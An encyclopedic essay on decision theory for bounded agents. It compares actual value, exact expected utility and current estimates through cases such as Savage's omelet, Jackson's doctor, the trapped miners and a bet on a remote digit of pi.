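# Choosing by true utility or by current estimate: decision theory for bounded agents

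## What "the best action" means in decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or should choose, among actions whose results are uncertain. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person, though economists apply the theory to firms and computer scientists apply it to programs. The orthodox version, expected utility theory, goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it its modern form between the 1920s and the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives its central rule as preferring the option with the "greatest expected desirability or value", as the agent judges value.

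People often shorten decision theory's advice to "take the action with the highest true utility". A bounded agent has too little time, memory or computing power to work out exactly how good its options are, so it cannot follow that advice. Instead, it takes whatever action looks best when it has to act. People have long disagreed about whether such an agent falls short of rationality, approximates it, or fully meets some other standard. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "best", which has three meanings here.

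### The expected utility formula

Most of the vocabulary comes from Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954). The book defines a state of the world as a description that leaves out no relevant aspect, and the true state as the one that actually holds. An outcome, or consequence, is anything that may happen to the person choosing. Each act leads to some outcome in each state.

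In Savage's omelet example, five good eggs are in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The outcomes in this table are Savage's. The numbers are illustrative, including the credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.2 that the egg is rotten.

| Act | Egg good (credence 0.8) | Egg rotten (credence 0.2) | Expected utility |
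|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet: 10 | no omelet, five good eggs lost: 0 | 8.0 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 9 | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 7 | 8.6 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, good egg wasted: 7 | five-egg omelet: 8 | 7.2 |

The last column comes from the expected utility formula:

EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

To find the expected utility of an act a, we multiply the agent's credence p(s) in each state s by the utility u(a, s) of a's outcome in that state, then add the products. For the saucer, this gives 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6, the highest of the three acts. Compared with the bowl, the saucer's utility is one unit lower if the egg is good, because of the washing-up, and seven units higher if it is rotten. A cook who put the chance of rottenness below one in eight should therefore use the bowl.

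Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, measured utilities by preferences between gambles, not by money or pleasure. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, Amsterdam least and Bangkok in between, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, and changing them preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. In the omelet table, a 7 means that the cook is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 7/10 chance of the clean six-egg omelet and a 3/10 chance of no omelet.

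Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified this averaging by proving that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet certain conditions will choose as though maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists three such conditions. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never form a cycle. Second, the agent considers a gamble ranked between two others exactly as good as some mixture of those two. Third, mixing another gamble into each of two gambles in the same proportion does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

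### Three values for one act

An act's *actual value* is how good its result would be, given how the world is. Breaking the egg into the bowl has the highest actual value if the egg is good, and throwing it away has the highest if it is rotten. Breaking it into the saucer doesn't have the highest actual value in either case.

Using the saucer has the highest *exact expected utility*, the probability-weighted average utility that a complete and correct calculation from the agent's evidence would give. Because it depends on that evidence, two cooks with different evidence about the same egg can have different exact expected utilities for the same act, even if neither has made a mistake.

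The *current estimate* is the value the agent assigns to an act at a given moment, after whatever thinking it has done so far. It is convenient to write it as

Vₜ(a) = EU(a) + eₜ(a)

where t is the moment and eₜ(a) is the error that remains. Say the cook is in a hurry, thinks "probably fine", and puts the bowl at 9.0 and the saucer at 8.5. The errors are +1.0 and −0.1, and the cook reaches for the bowl. A minute of arithmetic would bring both errors to zero and reverse the choice, though the cook would have learned nothing new about the egg.

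An error that is the same for every act doesn't change the ranking. The agent picks a worse act b over a better act a when eₜ(b) − eₜ(a) is larger than EU(a) − EU(b). In the kitchen example, the errors differ by 1.1 and the expected utilities by only 0.6, so the cook picks the worse act. More thought usually shrinks the errors, but the definition doesn't guarantee it, and a half-finished calculation can be further off than a first impression. The hasty cook may still get the better outcome, because if the egg is good, the bowl yields 10 and the careful cook's saucer only 9.

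Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler make much the same distinctions in a 2006 paper, which Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces in part. An alternative's "true value" is the expected utility an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting job, while the true value would cost millions to calculate. The realized value is a random draw whose average is the true value.

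A footnote in the same paper records the objection that this value should not be called "true", because it is subjective and depends on what the decision maker knows. The objection seems fair, since "true utility" can loosely mean either actual value or exact expected utility, and an argument that confuses the two will require rational agents to have knowledge they do not need. A smaller problem is that unlimited money would buy new evidence as well as more calculation, whereas exact expected utility holds the evidence fixed. *Decision theory as an aid to private choice* comes closer to exact expected utility with its "ideal judgment", the one that makes the best use of everything in the decider's mind at a given moment.

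### What the theory assumes, and what it does not

Decision theory does not require agents to know how things will turn out, though it is often criticized for doing so. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that expected utility is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so even perfect rationality does not require omniscience. Ramsey's 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility, and an agent can be perfectly consistent while being wrong about the facts.

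*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) notes that the gambles in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory have objective probabilities, such as the long-run frequencies in a casino, and that Savage extended the theory to events without them, such as horse races. But even von Neumann and Morgenstern's casino player knows only the odds, not where the ball will land. The charge does fit the "economic man", who has perfect foresight of the consequences of every choice, but expected utility theory does not require such an agent.

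What it cannot so easily do without is a calculation that is complete, correct and free. Bounded agents break three assumptions here.

*Logical omniscience* is the assumption that an agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. Decision theory inherits it from the axioms of probability, which require a rational agent to be certain of anything that follows from its certainties. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the problem with an offer of £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic the person already accepts, so by the axioms the person should be confident of it, but almost nobody is. Savage conceded in a footnote that his ideal person "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions", and he later worried about what the theory implies for a bet on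 a remote digit of pi.

*Costless calculation* is the assumption that working out the answer takes no time, memory or effort. Russell and Subramanian distinguish perfect rationality, which means doing the best thing at every instant, from what they call calculative rationality, which means eventually returning what would have been the right choice when deliberation began. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Memory is also limited. Schwarz calculates that an agent with opinions about 50 independent propositions needs, without further assumptions, a credence for each of their 2⁵⁰ combinations, which is over a quadrillion numbers, not counting utilities.

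Decision theory identifies the best act without requiring the agent to calculate expected utilities to find it. Schwarz gives the example of a walker who can turn left, turn right, or sit down to compute which is better and then do that. For an ideal agent, the third option is worth the larger of the first two minus the utility lost by sitting down, so it is never the best. The agent can choose by habit or instinct, as long as it chooses the right act. This answers the mistaken objection that the theory demands constant calculation, but it also exposes a real gap. An ideal agent has no use for calculation because it is already certain of whatever its evidence entails. A walker who has to think to know which way is better may gain a good deal by sitting down, but the formula has logical omniscience built in and so puts that gain at zero.

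The third assumption is *a given list of options*. The three rows in Savage's table are the options he chose to list. A cook who knows that rotten eggs tend to float could also test the egg in a glass of water, but calculating over the three rows won't reveal this fourth option. Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, says that real deciders fall short of the ideal in part by failing to consider alternatives beyond those the current situation suggests. Schwarz gives the everyday example of going to the shop and forgetting to buy soap.

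Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) quotes Savage's remark that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play chess by the principle. According to Binmore, Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a "small world", where the agent can examine every contingency in advance. Most important decisions don't meet that condition, although the omelet example does.

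### Norm, description and "as if"

How much these failures matter depends on how the theory is used. As a norm, it specifies how agents ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality compares it with arithmetic. Peano's axioms determine the right answer to a sum, though nobody teaches children from them, and a child's wrong answer is no evidence against them. The entry treats advice suited to a particular learner as a separate, prescriptive matter. The comparison helps only up to a point, because people disagree about what a rational choice is more often than about what a correct sum is, especially when no available agent could make that choice.

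As a description, the theory is a claim about how people actually choose. The ten-second factoring test shows that it is not literally true, but it might still be useful. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, observes that Savage himself was ready to treat it as a "crude and shallow empirical theory" within suitable limits.

The "as if" reading is more guarded. In a 1948 paper on gambling and insurance, which Starmer quotes, Milton Friedman and Savage hypothesised that people behave as if they had calculated and compared expected utilities. They expected readers to object that nobody consults a wiggly utility curve before buying a policy, but they thought this was irrelevant because the only test of the hypothesis was whether its predictions were accurate enough. That is a reasonable defence of a forecasting tool, but it doesn't help a chess player with two minutes left decide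 what to do.

In 1952 Friedman and Savage used the appeal of the axioms as norms to support them as a description of behavior. They argued that because people find the axioms appealing, and would not deliberately violate them, people probably tend to obey them. Starmer objects that this argument also needs the premise that people rarely act against principles they endorse. A theory of how the mind makes choices could support that premise, but the "as if" method was an attempt to do without such a theory. Likewise, laboratory evidence that people violate the axioms does not by itself refute them as norms, and axioms that survive every normative argument may still predict behavior badly.

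Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist who founded the study of bounded rationality, included the process of choosing in his theory. His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) argues that the classical rules make "severe demands" on the chooser. They require a definite payoff for every outcome, a complete ordering of payoffs and, where the rule uses them, definite probabilities. Simon found no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. His alternative, now known as satisficing, is to search until an option is good enough. A house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable takes the first offer that reaches it, and this aspiration level rises when good offers come easily and falls when they do not. Satisficing can greatly reduce the search. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a chess middle game allow about 10²⁴ continuations,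 and by looking only for a clearly good line he cut the number to examine to below 100. He also worked out the seller's optimal acceptance price, which equals the expected sale price if the seller refuses today and chooses optimally from then on, but he noted that computing it takes nearly complete knowledge of the probabilities of future offers. Russell and Subramanian complain that satisficing never became a general account of how a limited agent should be built, and their own proposal, bounded optimality, assesses the agent's whole program. Simon himself was ambivalent about the status of satisficing. He called human rationality at best an "extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the global kind, but in the same paper he insisted that how an organism should behave given its limits is a separate question from how it might act if it had fewer of them.

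## The doctor and the trapped miners: acting without the facts

In Savage's omelet example, breaking the sixth egg into a saucer has the highest exact expected utility, although it never has the highest actual value. The difference matters little when only an egg is at stake. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor in the same position, and philosophers still disagree about whether she ought to do what is actually best or what is best given her evidence.

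Jackson's doctor has three drugs. Drug B is sure to relieve the illness, with some uncomfortable side effects. Of drugs A and C, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill, and nothing the doctor knows favors either. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, gives the outcomes these illustrative values:

| Prescription | A is the cure (credence 0.5) | C is the cure (credence 0.5) | Exact expected utility |
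|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Drug B | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Drug C | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Nothing | −50 | −50 | −50 |

Drug B has by far the highest expected value. The doctor would have to be more than 87.5% sure that A was the cure for A's expected value to be higher. Yet she knows before prescribing B that it doesn't have the highest actual value in either column.

Donald Regan first published the second case in 1980, as a puzzle about two people pressing buttons. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, made it a case about miners. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability, and floodwater is rising. In the usual telling, the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the shaft the miners are in, everybody survives, but if they block the other, everybody drowns. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and only the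 lowest miner drowns.

| Act | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Almost everyone thinks the rescuers should block neither shaft. In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) expect most reasonable moral theories to agree, including those that don't simply count lives. But the rescuers can be certain that some other act would save one more person.

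This certainty makes the two cases useful. They show that doing whatever is most likely to be best, a natural fallback when people can't tell which act is best, can be a terrible rule. Drug A has a 50% chance of being the best choice and drug B has none, so the rule excludes the only safe drug.

### Three views of what the doctor ought to do

Objectivists hold that an agent ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. On this view the doctor ought to prescribe whichever of A and C is the cure, and prescribing B is wrong. G. E. Moore, who defended objectivism in 1912, allowed that people may justifiably say they ought to do something when it is very probably the best act. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this doesn't justify prescribing B, which is certainly not the best act. They add that nobody should speed through a blind intersection on a country road,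 even though there is very probably no car coming, in which case speeding through would be best. If the hazard were a mud puddle, the probabilities and the ranking of outcomes could be the same and speeding might be fine. They quote Allan Gibbard's diagnosis that facts about which act is best only rank the options, whereas a sensible choice also depends on how much better or worse each outcome is.

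The objectivist can give a better reply than Moore's by separating wrongness from blame. Graham does this in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, returning to a view he defended in 2010. In his example, Chen flips a light switch to help someone find a wallet, and the switch sets off a bomb that nobody could have known about, killing twenty people. Graham's objectivist says that Chen acted wrongly but is blameless, like a person who takes someone else's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake. Chen would even have deserved blame for refusing to flip the switch.

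Graham answers the complaint that objectivism gives no guidance under uncertainty by comparing it to hedonism, the theory that a person's well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Hedonism doesn't mention anyone's evidence, but a self-interested person can still use it by rating possible outcomes for pleasure and applying a reasonable decision theory to the ratings. A conscientious person can do the same with an objective moral theory. The doctor would then rate killing the patient as far worse than leaving some side effects, and choose B. This works, but only because the doctor considers how much better or worse the outcomes are, not just their order, and most of the guidance comes from the added decision theory.

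Objectivism also requires a fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, which the two examples stipulate. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, calls the foundations of objective consequentialism "highly dubious" and considers whether objective or evidential probabilities could rescue it. If nature is chancy, there may be no single outcome that drug A would have had, in which case its actual value is undefined unless somebody takes it.

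The rival view ties what an agent ought to do to the agent's own situation, though its defenders differ over the details. By Graham's classification, H. A. Prichard made it depend entirely on how the world seems to the agent. Jackson combined the agent's factual beliefs with the objective value of the outcomes, and Michael Zimmerman relies mainly on the agent's evidence but also on which options are really available. All three can say that prescribing B is right. Jackson's reason, which Feldman quotes, is that a guide to action must "in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's mind". The doctor doesn't know that A is the cure, so that fact can't guide her.

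Advice is harder to explain on this view. Suppose someone who saw the miners go down tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If "ought" depends on the rescuers' evidence, that seems false, yet it is what a well-informed adviser should say. Defenders can reply that the advice is itself new evidence, so it becomes true when the rescuers hear it. Kolodny and MacFarlane find two faults in this reply. The adviser would have no reason to say "no", because the rescuers' earlier judgment was right on the evidence they had then. And if the rescuers have good reason to distrust the adviser, they don't learn where the miners are, so the advice remains false. The objection is a good one against the view as an account of the word "ought". It is weaker against the view as an account of deliberation, since rescuers who have met no adviser still have to decide what to do.

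A third group of philosophers says that both sides are right because "ought" has an objective sense and a subjective one. Parfit calls an act objectively right if it would be what the agent ought to do if they knew all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given what they have reason to believe. He thinks objective rightness is a moral theory's ideal, but subjective rightness should guide decisions. By these definitions, blocking neither shaft is subjectively right but certain to be objectively wrong.

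Two senses of "ought" may not be enough. Kolodny and MacFarlane describe an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but understands the local water flow. If both shafts stay open, a clay wall will collapse, seal off A and flood B. If the rescuers block A, the sandbags will eventually give way, the water will divide and one miner will drown whichever shaft the group is in. So this adviser says the rescuers ought to block A. Blocking A is neither the best act in fact, because some riskier act would save all ten, nor the best act on the rescuers' evidence. More cases like this would call for more senses, which Jackson called an "annoying profusion of oughts".

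Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution is to give "ought" one meaning and assess it relative to a body of information. This also solves a puzzle. It seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and likewise for B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B, which contradicts the obvious answer that they ought to block neither. On Kolodny and MacFarlane's account, "if the miners are in A" adds that fact to the information before the "ought" applies, so the conditional is true. But even if the miners are in A, it doesn't follow that the rescuers ought to block A, because their information doesn't include that fact. The account therefore gives up the general validity of modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and P to Q. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, but the idea that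 "ought" is relative to information has lasted. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso 2025) lists it among the main features that a theory of words like "ought" should explain.

Graham rejects the appeal to several senses of "wrong" because a conscientious person who asks "What would it be wrong for me to do?" is asking one question. He may be right, but Jackson, Parfit and Graham's objectivist would all prescribe drug B. They disagree about whether to call prescribing it wrong, and a theory of choice can leave that open.

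### A standard that nobody follows

Objectivists often defend actual value by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes acts right, from a decision procedure, which an agent can follow to choose an act. Eugene Bales argued in 1971 that act-utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences, is a criterion and doesn't also have to be a decision procedure. In 1984 Peter Railton described a "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to acting for the best but may do better by not calculating, for instance when dealing with friends and family.

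The distinction is sound, and it answers the crude objection that actual value must be the wrong standard because nobody can calculate it. Jackson's case is a harder test because a good procedure usually leads to acts that often meet the criterion, but the sensible procedure for the doctor never does. If all that counted were how often she picked the act with the highest actual value, she should toss a coin between A and C, which would succeed half the time.

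The objectivist can justify B only by adding up how much value each act produces. Suppose a hundred doctors face separate cases like this one. If all of them prescribe A, about fifty patients recover and fifty die, for a total value of around zero. If all of them prescribe B, the total is 7,500. So actual value is still useful for scoring procedures, but "Choose the act with the highest actual value" fails as a goal for the doctor, even an approximate one.

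The distinction between a criterion and a procedure also helps objectivists' opponents. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar uses it to defend decision theory, which he says supplies, special cases aside, a criterion of subjective permissibility (permissibility in light of imperfect information) and not a procedure that people could carry out. Others, including the philosopher Holly Smith, would rather have procedures. Lazar answers that good procedures take practical wisdom and experience, which philosophers are not known for. That is reasonable, but if decision theory can be defended this way, nobody can reject actual value merely because agents can't work it out, since they mostly can't work out exact expected utility either.

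Feldman argues that expected utility is even harder to calculate than actual value. The procedure it seems to call for is to list every alternative and all its possible outcomes, assign each outcome a value and a probability, multiply the two, add up the results for each alternative, and perform the act with the highest total. Feldman imagines a doctor trying to do this. American doctors can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, in various doses and combinations, which makes well over a million alternatives. Each has thousands of possible outcomes, because an outcome is a whole way the world might go. The doctor has no number for the value of most of them, and the patient would be "dead and buried" before she finished. To calculate actual value, she would need to know only what each act would lead to and how good that would be. To calculate expected utility, she would need the value and probability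 of every outcome that might occur.

Feldman does exaggerate a little. He grants that the calculation can make sense when there are few treatments, known success rates and plenty of time. Elizabeth Harman suggested to him that people might be good at sensing which option has the highest expected utility without calculating it, just as they can know other things without deriving them. Feldman doubts that anyone but a mathematical savant could do this with a long list of numbers. It is more plausible that an experienced doctor could do it with a short list.

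Utilitarians such as J. J. C. Smart reply that rough estimates will do, and that in hard cases people may have to toss a penny. Feldman retorts that if rough methods are good enough for expected utility, they are good enough for actual value too. This seems wrong, because in the drug case a rough attempt to maximize actual value leads to A or C, while a rough attempt to maximize expected utility leads to B. An agent who can't meet either standard exactly still has to approximate one of them, and which one they approximate can determine whether a patient lives.

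### Every study on the desk

Now suppose the doctor has read forty trials of drugs A and C and remembers every result. Taken together, the trials make it 95% probable that A is the cure. But they used different doses and kinds of patient, so combining the results would take a day of statistical analysis, and this patient needs treatment in ten minutes. The doctor knows that the full calculation would strongly favor one drug, but she has no idea which.

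| Drug | Exact expected utility | Current estimate | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | −90 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| C | −90 | 0 | +90 |

The exact figure for A is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90. The doctor can't get it in time, so she prescribes B, as she did before. In Jackson's case, she knew that B didn't have the highest actual value. Now she also knows that it doesn't have the highest exact expected utility, because either A or C must score 90. Guessing would still be reckless, since a wrong guess gives the patient a drug that is 95% likely to kill.

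The arguments against choosing by actual value seem to apply to exact expected utility too. Jackson argued that a guide must be present to the agent's mind. The doctor has the trial results in mind but not what they jointly imply, which exact expected utility depends on. Gibbard's point about stakes also carries over. If A and C differed only in taste, a quick guess would be fine.

Kolodny and MacFarlane suggest that an agent ought to bring something about only if it is "choosable", meaning that the agent can knowingly perform some act that, given the information, is certain to bring it about. The rescuers can knowingly block shaft A, but they can't knowingly save all ten miners, so saving all ten isn't something they ought to do. Likewise, the hurried doctor can knowingly hand over drug A, but she can't knowingly hand over the drug that the trials favor.

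But their formal theory doesn't deliver that verdict. It represents an agent's information as the set of possible worlds that might be actual for all the agent knows. Whatever follows logically from the known facts holds in all of those worlds. If the trial results together entail that the evidence favors A, the theory treats the doctor as already having that conclusion. This is logical omniscience again, in an account of "ought" meant for people with limited information. A theory for hurried doctors would have to treat conclusions the doctor hasn't reached more like facts the doctor hasn't learned. Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that unlearned mathematics and unlearned facts are on a par.

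In work that culminated in *Making Morality Work* (2018), Smith asks what to do about principles that agents can't use. She distinguishes three responses. The austere response keeps the principle and attributes the failure to the agent's limitations. On the pragmatic response, a principle nobody can use is defective and should be replaced with a usable one. The hybrid response, which she favors, keeps the original principle as the account of what makes acts right and adds a ranked set of decision guides. Agents should use the highest-ranked guide they can apply.

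The hurried doctor, for example, cannot apply "maximize exact expected utility" until ten minutes have passed. A cruder guide, "choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad", needs no probabilities. The worst outcomes are −100 for A and C, −50 for doing nothing and 75 for B, so the doctor can quickly choose B. This rule belongs low in the ranking because it would be far too cautious in many other cases. For instance, it would forbid a drug with a one-in-a-million risk of death.

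Graham credits Smith with explaining clearly what usability is, but doubts that she shows morality must be usable to be true. He argues that no theory is usable by everybody, since some people make a logical mistake whenever they apply a general principle to a particular case. If a theory has to be usable only by somewhat idealized agents, its defenders must specify how idealized, and the austere theorist will idealize them fully. This is a fair challenge to the pragmatic response, but it matters less to a hybrid theorist, who lets the top principle be unusable and only has to say which guide suits which agent.

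### Missing evidence and poor reasoning

The main objection to moving from exact expected utility to the current estimate is that missing evidence excuses people but poor reasoning doesn't. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug because nobody has run the decisive trial hasn't reasoned badly, but one who has the trial results and gets the arithmetic wrong has. Parfit builds this distinction into his definition of subjective rightness, which depends on what agents ought to believe, because unreasonable beliefs "cannot justify" their acts. If the standard were just the current estimate, nobody who acted on their own estimate could be criticized, however unreasonable it was. That would include the hasty cook in the last section, who overrated the bowl.

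An example from Feldman is decisive against the current estimate in its raw form. Someone who knows he is bad at calculating expected utilities looks at a few dozen alternatives and a fraction of their outcomes, settles on one, and ignores several wise advisers who warn that it is too risky. He sincerely believes that it has the highest expected utility, and by luck he is right. The results are horrible, and it would be odd to hold him blameless because he followed his own estimate.

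But the hurried doctor hasn't reasoned badly by leaving out a piece of reasoning that nobody could do in ten minutes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports Christopher Cherniak's calculation that a full consistency check on just 140 independent beliefs would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Some philosophers conclude that complete consistency is the wrong standard for human beings, on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Others keep it as an ideal to approach. Neither view requires calling people careless for not finishing the check.

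Honest mistakes complicate the objection further. Another of Feldman's doctors looks up all the figures, calculates carefully and checks the result twice, but solar radiation makes his pocket calculator give a wrong result, and he chooses the wrong treatment. He is surely blameless, even though he doesn't maximize expected utility on his evidence. His drunken colleague keeps making arithmetical mistakes, gives up and hands over the first bottle in the drawer. It happens to be the treatment with the highest expected utility, but he still deserves blame.

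Missing evidence isn't always an excuse either. A doctor who never asks about allergies is at fault for not knowing about them. Lazar accordingly reads the medical rule "first, do no harm" as referring to the information a doctor *ought* to have. People may neglect to gather facts or do calculations, or they may be unable to, so we can't tell whether ignorance is excusable just from whether a fact or a calculation is missing.

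A more defensible standard than the raw estimate is therefore the best estimate the agent could have reached with the time, skill and tools available. By that standard, the hurried doctor and the doctor with the faulty calculator both do well, while the drunk and the stubborn person who calculates badly do badly. Reasoning still differs from facts, because the doctor can always get a little further with the statistics at her desk but can't get the result of a trial nobody has run. If she has ten minutes and stops thinking after one, she can't excuse herself by saying that the full calculation takes a day, unless the other nine minutes wouldn't have helped.

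## A bet on a distant digit of pi: acting without the calculation

The trials left the hurried doctor in some doubt about which drug was the cure, and she had no time to work out how much. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage described a case with only the second problem. Someone has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. No evidence about the world bears on the answer, and anyone who knows what pi is could work it out with enough time. Savage wrote that to comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

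Suppose the prize for naming the digit is 100, a wrong answer wins nothing, and the computation costs 500. Computing the digit guarantees the prize, so it is worth 100 − 500 = −400. A contestant with no reason to favor any digit has one chance in ten of guessing right, so a guess is worth 10. Computing would beat guessing only if it cost less than 90.

| Act | Exact expected utility | Current estimate | Error in the estimate |
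|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit that is in fact right | 100 | 10 | −90 |
| Name any one of the other nine | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Compute the digit, then name it | −400 | −400 | 0 |

Any sensible person would guess. But the axioms of probability require logical omniscience, and the digit follows from the definition of pi, so the right digit has probability 1, the other nine have probability 0, and the best act is to name the right one immediately. An agent that satisfied the axioms would already know the answer and have no reason to spend 500. A real person can comply only by computing the digit or by being lucky.

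In the omelet and drug cases, exact expected utility was easier to defend than actual value because it didn't depend on facts the agent had no way of knowing. It loses that advantage here, because nothing about the world is uncertain and every act's exact expected utility therefore equals its actual value. Savage was inclined to believe that making allowance for the time and effort that thinking takes would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

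### Hacking's reply

The philosopher Ian Hacking's answer in the same journal, *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012; first published 1967), distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, a known algorithm would settle the question but takes too much computation to run, as with the digit of pi. In the second, nobody knows an algorithm. In the third, the question belongs to an undecidable class, for which no algorithm can give the right answer every time, such as the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop.

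Hacking also describes two men guessing about the products of binary numbers and about stops on the London Underground. Arithmetic would settle the first kind of question and a map the second, but someone who has used neither is in much the same position with both. He can be more or less confident, take or refuse a bet at given odds, and go to some trouble to find out. Orthodox theory allows uncertainty about the stops but not about the product, and Hacking sees no good reason for the difference.

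*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar pair of examples. In both, someone knows exactly what program a computer is running but can't predict its output. In the first, the output depends on a coin toss that the person didn't see. In the second, it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. Thinking can reveal the digit but not how the coin landed. This difference matters to someone deciding whether to think for longer, but much less to someone who has to bet now.

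A bet also needs a rule for settling it. Under Hacking's betting contract, a bet pays only when the truth is found out, so a ticket on a digit that nobody ever computes pays nothing. This rule allows bets on all three kinds of question. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, more cautiously considers only problems that an algorithm can decide, because a bet on a statement with neither a proof nor a refutation has no defined outcome. Hacking's contract covers more questions, but its prices can be harder to interpret. Someone who doubts that a question will ever be settled should pay less than the full prize for a pair of tickets, one on the claim and one on its negation, because both may go unpaid. The prices measure confidence in the claim itself only if the parties return the stakes on unsettled bets or expect to find out the answer.

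The last step of the reply is to weaken the axioms. In their usual form, they say that no probability is below 0, that every logical truth has probability 1, and that the probabilities of two logically incompatible claims add up to the probability that one or the other is true. Hacking keeps this structure but replaces logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows:

- A claim has probability 1 if the person knows that it is true.
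- The probabilities of two claims add up in the usual way if the person knows that they can't both be true.

In this setting, a person can know P, and know that P implies Q, without knowing Q, because they have never put the two together.

The contestant knows that exactly one of the ten digits occupies the position, so the ten credences must add up to 1, but none has to be 0 because the contestant doesn't know that any particular digit is wrong. A credence of 0.1 in each digit satisfies the weakened axioms. With these credences, a guess is worth 10 and the computation is worth −400, so the theory now recommends guessing.

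### Sure losses and well-informed bookmakers

The usual defense of the strong axioms is the Dutch book argument, which treats a credence as a price. An agent with credence 0.3 in a claim will buy or sell, for 0.30, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. If the agent's credences break the axioms, a bookmaker can offer trades that the agent considers fair individually but that together lose it money however things turn out. Whether this shows anything wrong with the contestant depends on what "however things turn out" means.

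The first contestant has a credence of 0.2 in each digit. The bookmaker sells this person all ten tickets for a total of 2. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so the contestant loses 1. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about pi to do this, and the contestant could have foreseen the loss.

The sensible contestant has a credence of 0.1 in each digit. Suppose the digit is in fact a 4. The bookmaker buys the ticket on 4 from the contestant for 0.10 and collects 1. The contestant loses 0.90 in every logically possible world, because the digit is a 4 in all of them. By the orthodox argument, this contestant is irrational, like the first. But the bookmaker had to know the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with pointing out in 1990 that a bookmaker can run this kind of Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. Losing money to somebody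 who has done the computation is a reason to be careful about whom you bet with, but it is no more a sign of irrationality than losing to somebody who has already heard the result of a race.

If a loss counts as sure only when the agent can tell from what it knows that it will lose, the argument still rules out the first contestant but no longer rules out the second. It therefore supports the weakened axioms but not logical omniscience.

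The weakened axioms are too permissive. Someone with a credence of 0.91 that the digit is a 9, and 0.01 in each of the others, satisfies them and would pay up to 91 for a place in the game. Garrabrant and colleagues say they would be suspicious of anyone who was almost sure, for no reason, that some very remote digit was a 9. They also object that earlier proposals, including Hacking's, don't require an agent to respect an implication until somebody has proved it, and don't specify what the agent's probabilities should be before then.

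We can't tell from one digit whether 0.1 is a better credence than 0.91. MacFie points out that when there is only a single question, the best possible output is the truth. Ten one-line programs each print a different digit without computing anything, and one of them wins the prize, but the contestant doesn't know which. So we have to assess a method of assigning credences on a whole class of questions.

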